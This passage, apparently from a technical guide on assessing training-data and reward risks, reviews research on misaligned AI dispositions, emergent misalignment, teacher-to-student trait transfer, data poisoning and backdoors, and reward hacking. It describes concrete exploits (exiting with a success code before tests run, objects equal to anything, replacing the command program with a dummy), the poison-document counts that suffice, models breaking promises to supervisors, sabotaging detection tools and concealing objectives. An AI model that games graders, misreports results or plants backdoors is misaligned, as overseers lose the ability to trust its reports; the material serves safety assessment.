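Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from AI safety literature. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and interviews, and each of these had about 2,800 synthetic documents of either kind written around its scenario. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no such documents, so they show whether an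 effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training texts. Tice and colleagues put every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

The table shows the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two rows are from a follow-up experiment on timing.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
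|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Alignment texts throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Misalignment texts throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misalignment texts in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Misalignment texts after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

On the article questions, the base models in the four main conditions ranked in the expected order: 9% with alignment texts, 31% filtered, 45% unfiltered and 51% with misalignment texts. The alignment texts also had a large effect on answers to the textbook questions, but the misalignment texts had almost none. What the model learned from the misalignment texts therefore seems to apply mainly to scenarios close to those they described.

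### What later training passes on

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference optimisation. The post-training figures in the table come from tests that began with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. In these tests, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases and the model trained with alignment texts did so in 9%, so the benefit of the alignment texts largely persisted after post-training.

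The misalignment rate of the model with misalignment texts throughout its training fell to 21%, well below that of the unfiltered model. The wording of the instruction doesn't explain this, because the gap was about as wide when the models were told only that they were AI assistants (27% against 41%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of a bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it. They did not test this explanation, and it may not be complete, because the model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, when the proportion of misalignment texts was still the same as before. They found no clear reason for that earlier drop.

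In the follow-up, they held the misalignment texts back until midtraining for one model, and until a short extra phase after it for another. Each was trained on about 500 million tokens of these texts, roughly a tenth as many as the earlier model. The effect was much larger, and this time it persisted. After post-training, both models were about nine points above the unfiltered one.

An analyst cannot estimate the effect of a data hazard after post-training by measuring it in the base model and multiplying by a constant, because the share that remained varied across these results. Compared with the unfiltered model on the article questions, the late misalignment texts raised the base model's misalignment rate by 22.5 and 28.8 points, of which 39% and 32% remained after post-training. About 42% of the benefit of filtering remained, and 68% of the benefit of the alignment texts. The effect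 of the misalignment texts spread throughout training changed sign. The risk model should therefore use the probability of the disposition given the combination of the data, the stage at which they entered and the post-training, and the developer has to measure that probability after post-training.

Researchers also dispute how firmly pretrained tendencies resist later training. Ji and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. If so, a hazard that post-training seemed to remove could return when a customer fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose. Tice and colleagues tested for this effect by training their finished models on another 1.86 million harmless conversations, covering multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training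 had left them. This is reassuring for this kind of further training, although the test covered only one dataset and one model size.

The question format limits what these rates can show. With two options, a model that answers at random scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option, because the options appear in both orders. The 51% for the base model with misalignment texts could therefore come from a model with no tendency either way. The unfiltered model it is compared with also showed the strongest bias towards one position. The rates of 67% and 74% in the follow-up and of 9% with alignment texts are much harder to explain this way.

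Choosing a lettered answer is also very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would involve long tasks and tools, which models of this size can't handle. The coding company could use the experiment as evidence that texts about AI can shift a model's disposition, and perhaps in which direction, but it could not use 34% as the share of tasks in which an agent misbehaves.

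Each condition also had only one training run, and the published error margins reflect only the wording of the prompts. Ordinary training can reach similar scores. Olmo 2, a published model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action in 7.7% of cases under the same instruction, slightly less often than the model with alignment texts. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two pipelines differ in many ways. But the safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have reduced the effect of the pretraining data.

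### Narrow flaws in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, but a flaw in them can have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley's team fine-tuned models that already had safety training on coding answers with security holes. The models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. Some of the answers endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding.

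The control groups matter most for someone screening data. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. A scanner that looks for security holes would flag both the educational dataset and the dangerous one.

Later researchers found the same effect with bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on such datasets, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one whose pretraining data included alignment texts. Good pretraining data did not protect against bad fine-tuning data. Misalignment can also result from reward hacking, even when the data contains no bad examples.

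Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, asked where the bad behaviour spreads. They distinguished a request's domain (its subject) from its task (what the model has to do). They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), with 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations. They then fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all 12, and on a broader set covering 29 subjects. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, the second threshold serving to exclude gibberish.

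Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but it criticised and summarised better than it tutored. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user directly what to do. The pattern also held in an artificial language in which Askin and colleagues controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were.

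If the suspect data are careless code reviews, a developer should therefore first test the model's reviews of other things, such as budgets or contracts. The test prompts must also allow an answer that is both harmful and coherent. Requests to summarise a passage of mathematics give a model little chance to produce one, so a test made up of them would detect little misalignment even in a badly misaligned model.

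Askin and colleagues also used the artificial language to test how pretraining and fine-tuning interact. They raised the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned on misaligned answers in one domain. Misalignment in the other domains rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. The pretraining shares are extreme and the model was small, but the result is a reason not to treat the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning set as independent hazards.

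Further training on good answers can reduce misalignment on standard tests without removing it in every context. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations, misalignment on the broad test set fell to nearly zero. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that did better on standard tests the more they were trained on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Even after the largest amount of this training, however, they still gave misaligned answers when the instructions set up a coding context. An analyst who records a low probability after such a repair should make sure the test covered the context of the original bad data, and should say which other contexts it covered.

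### Traits passed on by a teacher model

In the cases so far, someone reading the data could in principle find something wrong in it. That isn't possible with subliminal learning, where a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher even from outputs that have nothing to do with the trait.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In their best-known example, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or worked reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even after filtering meant to remove any sign of the trait. Later work traced the transfer to a small set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have produced different outputs.

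Askin and colleagues compared three ways of training the student. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose.

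They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which gave misaligned answers in 6.7% of cases before any of this. The misaligned teachers, built from the same model, gave them in 83.3%. These are the students' average rates afterwards:

| Training method | Harmless prompts on many subjects | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
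| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

A second model had removed any misaligned answers to the many-subject prompts before the student imitated or matched them. Training on mathematics passed on some of the trait, but much less, even though it used about six times as many examples. Even when the student learned to match the teacher's predictions on correct answers that came with the problems rather than from the teacher, its rate was 21.8%.

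In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own answers rather than on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues tried filtering here too, discarding the student's misaligned answers before each update. About 80% to 85% of the answers remained, and after three rounds of training the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

They also separated the teacher's effect from that of the text. A teacher that had learned to tutor badly in medicine supervised a student on answers from another model, which had learned to summarise badly in sports. The student's average rate was 51.7%, against 52.8% with the first teacher's own answers. When the second model supervised a student on the first model's answers, the rate was 12.8%. The choice of teacher therefore mattered far more than the source of the text. The kind of prompt mainly determined how much of the trait passed to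 the student, as the mathematics results show.

A developer who distils from another model should therefore list the teacher as a separate source in the inventory, and record the probability that the student has the trait, given the trait in the teacher, the training method and the type of data. Teacher and student started from the same model in these experiments, and the rates may be quite different for a student from another family. Distilling from an aligned teacher can also help, since it brought misaligned students back close to their original rates with all three methods.

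### Deliberate poisoning

Poisoning means planting documents in the training data so that a model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. For the risk model, the main question is whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data or on the number of poisoned documents. If the share matters, larger corpora are safer because the attacker has to plant more documents. If the number matters, a larger corpus offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

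Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. The planted behaviour was harmless: producing gibberish after a trigger. With 250 documents, it appeared in models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The behaviour did not appear with 100 documents.

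They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same for an agent's behaviour, though it took more poisoned examples to change it.

For backdoors, the analyst should count poisoned documents rather than measure their share of the corpus. Suppose that 3,000 poisoned documents reach a developer's raw data and a filter removes 90% of them. The remaining 300 are a negligible share of the corpus, but they exceed the 250 that were enough in the experiment. A filter that removes 95% leaves 150, which falls in the untested range between 100 and 250. The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour and may differ for others.

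The probability that a backdoor matters in use then has three factors:

P(backdoor acts) = P(enough documents enter the corpus) × P(the behaviour survives later training, given that they do) × P(the trigger occurs in use, given that it survives)

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated one input to the first factor in the form a pipeline model needs. They multiplied the probabilities that a text gets onto a given web page, that a crawler then captures it, and that the developer's filters then keep it. For the route they studied, the product was 0.13% per page. To calculate the first factor, the analyst still needs to estimate how many attempts an attacker would make.

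The second factor is in dispute. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, though they saw one backdoor fade slowly as training continued on clean text. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a backdoor in agents. It survived clean post-training more often in larger models, though it weakened sharply as the poison became rarer. The studies planted different behaviours, and even the largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, so the estimate for a commercial model should be a wide range.

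For other kinds of damage, the share of harmful documents in the data is a better measure than their number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text, depending on the corrupted fraction of its data, the model's size and how far training has progressed. For general attitudes of the kind Tice and colleagues measured, neither number nor share is enough, because a tenth of the texts did more harm when they came late in training. The inventory should therefore record the number of documents, their share of the data and the stage at which they entered.

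### Filtering compared with adding good examples

A developer who finds a hazard in the training data can remove the bad material or add good material. Tice and colleagues tried both, separately and together. On the article questions, filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, and adding alignment texts lowered it by 36. After post-training, the rate was 33.5% with neither, 27.7% with filtering, 9.3% with alignment texts and 7.3% with both.

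One likely reason is that a model that has read almost nothing about AI has no example to follow. Removing stories of misbehaviour doesn't show a model how an AI system should act when it is about to be shut down, but the added texts did.

The comparison somewhat favours the added texts because the article questions used the same scenarios. The texts did nearly as well on the textbook questions, but those came from the same field and were written by the same model. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction in which AI characters behave admirably, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This helped far less than the texts about specific high-stakes decisions, so a developer can't assume that any positive writing about AI will be enough.

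Filtering reduced the average score on seven capability tests by about one point, while adding alignment texts reduced it by two to four points. The keyword filter was deliberately broad, and it removed a podcast transcript that was mainly about networking. Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 misalignment documents in a sample they had labelled, while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so its success on those documents is not independent evidence of how much it misses elsewhere.

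Whether it is better to filter out harmful text or add good text depends on the hazard. Filtering suits dangerous knowledge, and earlier work found that careful filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. Developers may also be wise to filter out detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's reasoning. Adding good text does almost nothing against a backdoor, because it lowers the proportion of poisoned documents but not their number. Neither remedy helped against emergent misalignment when applied to the pretraining data, so developers have to correct the fine-tuning data.

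*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, SafeLM, which filtered the training data, rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, added examples of refusals and moral reasoning, and tagged harmful passages so that the model could be steered away from them later.

### What content screening cannot see

Screening training documents one at a time for bad content can miss hazards. A teacher model's trait can pass to a student model through mathematics answers that are all correct, and a poisoned document can look like any other page. Training on insecure code can be harmful or harmless, depending on the request that surrounds the code. The same texts about misaligned AI systems can lower or raise the final misalignment rate, depending on when they appear in training. Screening existing documents also cannot identify examples that are missing from the data.

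Evidence about these hazards has to come instead from records of where the data came from, tests of the teacher, training comparisons, and data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to the examples that contributed to it.

A clean screening result should therefore lower the probability of a hazard without bringing it to zero. Suppose the analyst begins with a 10% chance that a source is hazardous, and the screen catches 80% of the hazards that are visible in the text and never raises a false alarm. If all hazards were visible, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 2%. If only half of them are, the screen catches 40% overall, and the chance after a clean result is still about 6%:

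0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 0.0625

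## Assessing what rewards and preference training instil

Training data determine which behaviours a model can imitate, and post-training makes some of them far more frequent than others. The Bayesian network for the coding agent represents this step as P(D | R), the probability that the agent acquires a disposition to falsify results given a flawed reward. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know how judgements of single answers produce a general tendency, and how broadly that tendency generalises.

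### From comparisons to a score

Most methods of preference training assume that each answer has a score, r, and that a rater's choice between two answers depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To build a reward model, the developer takes a language model, modifies it to output a single number, and adjusts it until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

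Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise this score, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

maximise: average r − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution, in which Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1:

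P_trained(answer) = P_start(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model. It uses the solution above to write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, puts that expression into the pairwise formula, and fits the assistant directly to the raters' choices. A bias in the comparisons can reach the assistant with or without a separate reward model.

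### A small bonus and its effect

Suppose the coding agent sometimes puts a green tick at the top of its report, regardless of the quality of the work. When two reports are otherwise equal, raters choose the one with the tick 55% of the time, perhaps because it looks finished. The reward model fits this preference by giving reports with a tick a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The starting model uses a tick in 10% of reports, or odds of 1 to 9, and training multiplies those odds by e^(0.2/β).

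| β | Reports with a tick after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that the raters barely had becomes the agent's normal way of writing.

A tick is harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to false reports. Suppose that some tests failed, and that the reward model adds 0.2 for a confident report but only 0.1 for an accurate one, because the raters seldom checked accuracy. A confident false report then scores 0.1 higher than a hesitant accurate one. If the starting model writes the false report in 1% of such cases, training with β = 0.05 raises that to about 7%.

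These percentages are the end points of ideal training on one kind of request. Real training usually stops earlier, and it adjusts a network that handles all requests, so a change made for coding reports can also affect reports on other subjects. The reward alone doesn't determine how far the change spreads. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training, so the scores could not show which habit the agent had learned.

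Looking inside the network might eventually help show what preference training instils. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied the internal activity of a tuned model into its untuned version, one layer at a time, and found that the middle layers had the most influence on which answers the model favoured. But the experiment covered only one small model and 80 pairs of answers. The tuned version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may explain little of the effect.

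### Hazards in rewards and preference data

| Hazard | How it arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rater bias | Raters favour long, confident or flattering answers, or lack the time to check them | Scores rise while accuracy doesn't, and experts with more time reverse many of the choices |
| Biased reward model | The reward model began as a language model and keeps associations from its own pretraining | Reward models built from different base models on the same comparisons disagree, mostly on subjects the comparisons hardly cover |
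| Exploitable grader | The program that gives the reward checks less than its designers wanted | Attempts earn full marks but fail an independent check |
| Reward that spreads | Training for one setting changes behaviour in others | The behaviour turns up in requests that the reward never scored |

A model may exploit biases in its reward model without making them obvious. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit such biases while concealing that objective. The model is meant for auditors to practise on, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result, but it does show that an assessor shouldn't rely on asking a model about its objectives.

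Exploitable graders are easier to study, because a researcher can build a second grader without the flaw. *Countdown-Code* gives models arithmetic puzzles to solve in code, and records both whether the tests pass and whether the mathematics is right. An attempt that passes the tests but gets the mathematics wrong is a reward hack. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's examples taught the student model to hack even when only 1% of the examples contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then made the hacks more frequent and spread them beyond the original domain.

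A low rate of hacking before reinforcement learning therefore does little to rule out a high rate afterwards. Suppose an agent tries an exploit in 0.1% of its attempts at tasks it cannot solve honestly, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 where an honest failure earns 0. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^10, or about 22,000, so the agent ends up using it in 96% of these attempts. On tasks the agent can solve, honest work earns the same reward, so training does not favour the exploit. The hazard thus depends on task difficulty as well as the grader.

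### Whether reward hacking spreads

An agent that edits tests may have learned one trick, a range of tricks, or something much broader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a progression in which repeated training against an imperfect evaluator turns a local shortcut into a general strategy of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. Researchers disagree about how often this progression occurs and how far it goes.

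The main evidence for a broad effect is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They told a pretrained model about a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents added to its training or in its instructions. One trick ends the program with a success code before the tests have run. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks and came from Anthropic's real training runs.

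The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to the training tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, which suggests that the cheating itself was the cause.

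MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies. The first was to prevent the hacks. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training on chat-style requests improved the model's behaviour in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. The third and most surprising was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't train the model to act like a rule-breaker.

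Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2026 on open models got mixed results. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on programming-contest problems with three known exploits. When the models had learned about the exploits only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. Average misalignment in the Olmo models ranged from about 6% to 13%. Most of it came from one test in which a model could blame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. However, the smaller Olmo model also drifted towards misalignment when the exploits were switched off. The documents alone raised the misalignment score in two of the four models, contrary to Anthropic's finding. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help either. On the two tests that showed the most misbehaviour, the highest rates came from models whose instructions had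 permitted hacking.

A different experiment in 2026 left out the documents, and its models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, discovered exploits for themselves in a wide range of coding environments. The gpt-oss model replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Hacking spread to some unfamiliar coding tasks, though the models often gave up after one idea. Training made essentially no difference on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests. Fine-tuning on bad examples could make both models broadly misaligned, so they were not simply immune.

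Several things could explain the disagreement. The synthetic documents may teach a model to treat separate exploits as one kind of misconduct, which it then generalises. Anthropic's models may have a more consistent character across situations, so a change in one context affects the others. Or the open models may have had too little training. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, an analyst's estimate of broad misalignment after reward hacking should span a wide range starting near zero, and a wider one if the training data discuss reward hacking. The evidence that hacking spreads to similar coding tasks is much stronger.

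Whether training on some exploits leads a model to use others depends on the model and the instructions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has a grader that it can fool, and one secure grader checks the real result. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, gpt-oss models used the remaining ones more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

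Assessors should test remedies as carefully as they test for the hazard. Højmark and colleagues cite *Conditional misalignment* as a reason to doubt that inoculation prompting removes the problem. An assessor who finds a low rate of misbehaviour after inoculation should therefore also test the model with the prompt's permission to misbehave withdrawn.

### Measuring reward-seeking

An agent that reports failed tests honestly may do so because its developers want honesty, or because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards honesty, the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model adapts its behaviour to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards by skipping difficult tests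 out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly when a good grader is evaluating it.

To test whether a model is serving the grader rather than the user or developer, researchers change what the model believes and observe how its behaviour changes. They fine-tune it on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and textbooks that describe a world in which the new belief is true. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test.

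Changing the belief about the grader alone turned out to be insufficient. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse:

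grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer opposes it − rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader opposes it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The experiments used three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Most results are given as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

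The method was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the user and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time. On three other coding tests, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training had reduced this tendency.

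They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over every rival authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise in the grader's lead was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

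The most important result for a risk model concerns honesty. In one test, an AI model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. According to the documents given to one copy of the model, the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
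|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the first belief hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader rewards honesty did. A developer who trained this model with an honesty grader might see excellent scores and know little about how it would act without one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

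Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The style in question was the choice between two ways of building a list in Python. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking more strongly, which mildly supports the measure.

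The evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it seeks reward little or that the documents were poor. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would have had. An analyst can use the results to justify an arrow from the amount of reinforcement learning to reward-seeking, but should not use the 87% figure in a risk model of a deployed agent.

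### Preferences measured by forced choice

Reward-seeking is one aim a model might have, and researchers can look more broadly by asking a model to choose between many outcomes and inferring what it favours. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question showed two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

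They summarised the answers with a utility, a number for how much the model favours each outcome. Utility here varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and Φ is the cumulative normal curve:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

If the mean for x is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x in 84% of cases. The formula works much like the pairwise preference model, but it is used to score outcomes from the language model's own choices, whereas a reward model learns to score answers from raters' choices.

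Larger models fitted the formula better and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and the largest models did so in less than 1%. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Judging by its inferred preferences, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The utilities of larger models also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If they are right, the rewards used in training may have had little effect on a given preference in the finished model.

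Critics reply that the questions help create the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from 11 countries, asking GPT-4o to answer on two rating scales. The model ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose the midpoint for every pair on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

Mazeika and colleagues had considered that a model might be indifferent between two options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders treats "always A" as a 50–50 choice, which accounts for pairs where the model has no preference and made the utilities fit better in many models. The unequal values for lives remained after averaging. They also noted that a model may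 deny favouring one country when asked outright. "No preference" could therefore be an accurate answer or a trained response to a sensitive question, and an analyst can't tell which by asking more questions of the same kind.

A related objection is that models' preferences depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, changed their phrasing, punctuation and option labels, and placed them inside software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, consider such changes superficial. They had five models make choices as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but the order within categories varied a good deal. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region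 equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. When comparing countries, all five models favoured the Global North more when asked directly, without a task, than they did on average across contexts.

When a model writes a Reddit post, its choices may reflect what such a post would contain rather than its own preferences. This matters little for risk analysis, because a deployed system always has some task. People are also inconsistent in this way. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgements shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of questions. Sensitivity to wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preferences, but it is a good reason not to use a precise exchange rate from a single format.

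For a risk model, the more serious gap is between stated choices and behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences are coherent within that format. However, as the paper's title indicates, they did not become incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reviews related work from the same year. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence when they inferred preferences from what models did. Huang and colleagues found that different models describe their values almost identically but often behave quite differently from their descriptions. An assessor can use forced choices to decide which behaviours to test, but should take the risk model's probabilities from the tests.

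### What to record for each reward environment

A reward environment is a set of tasks with its own grader, and one training run may use many environments. Their flaws differ, so each environment needs its own record. The figures below are invented for an environment where the coding agent can write to the test folder. The control is a model trained the same way, but with the folder locked.

| Entry | What it should contain | Coding agent |
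|---|---|---|
| Flaw | What earns reward without the intended work, and how someone found it | A passing report earns full reward, even if the agent edited the tests; found by reading attempts |
| Exploitation rate | Share of high-scoring attempts that fail a secure check, at several points in training | Of 2,000 attempts each time: 0.1% at the start, 4% midway, 31% at the end |
| Spread to held-out situations | Rates for new exploits, other tasks and other misbehaviour, with those of the control | New coding exploits 12% (control 1%); false claims in other reports 3% (control 2%); sabotage 0 of 300 (control 0 of 300) |
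| Confidence | Number of training runs, ranges, and what the tests left out | Two runs; fair for coding, low for everything else; no test of reward-seeking |

Measuring the exploitation rate requires a grader that the agent cannot fool, or people who read a sample of the attempts. The trend in this rate matters more than its first value, since training can make a rare exploit more frequent. The assessor should also record how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model, and whether the training instructions forbade, permitted or ignored the exploit.

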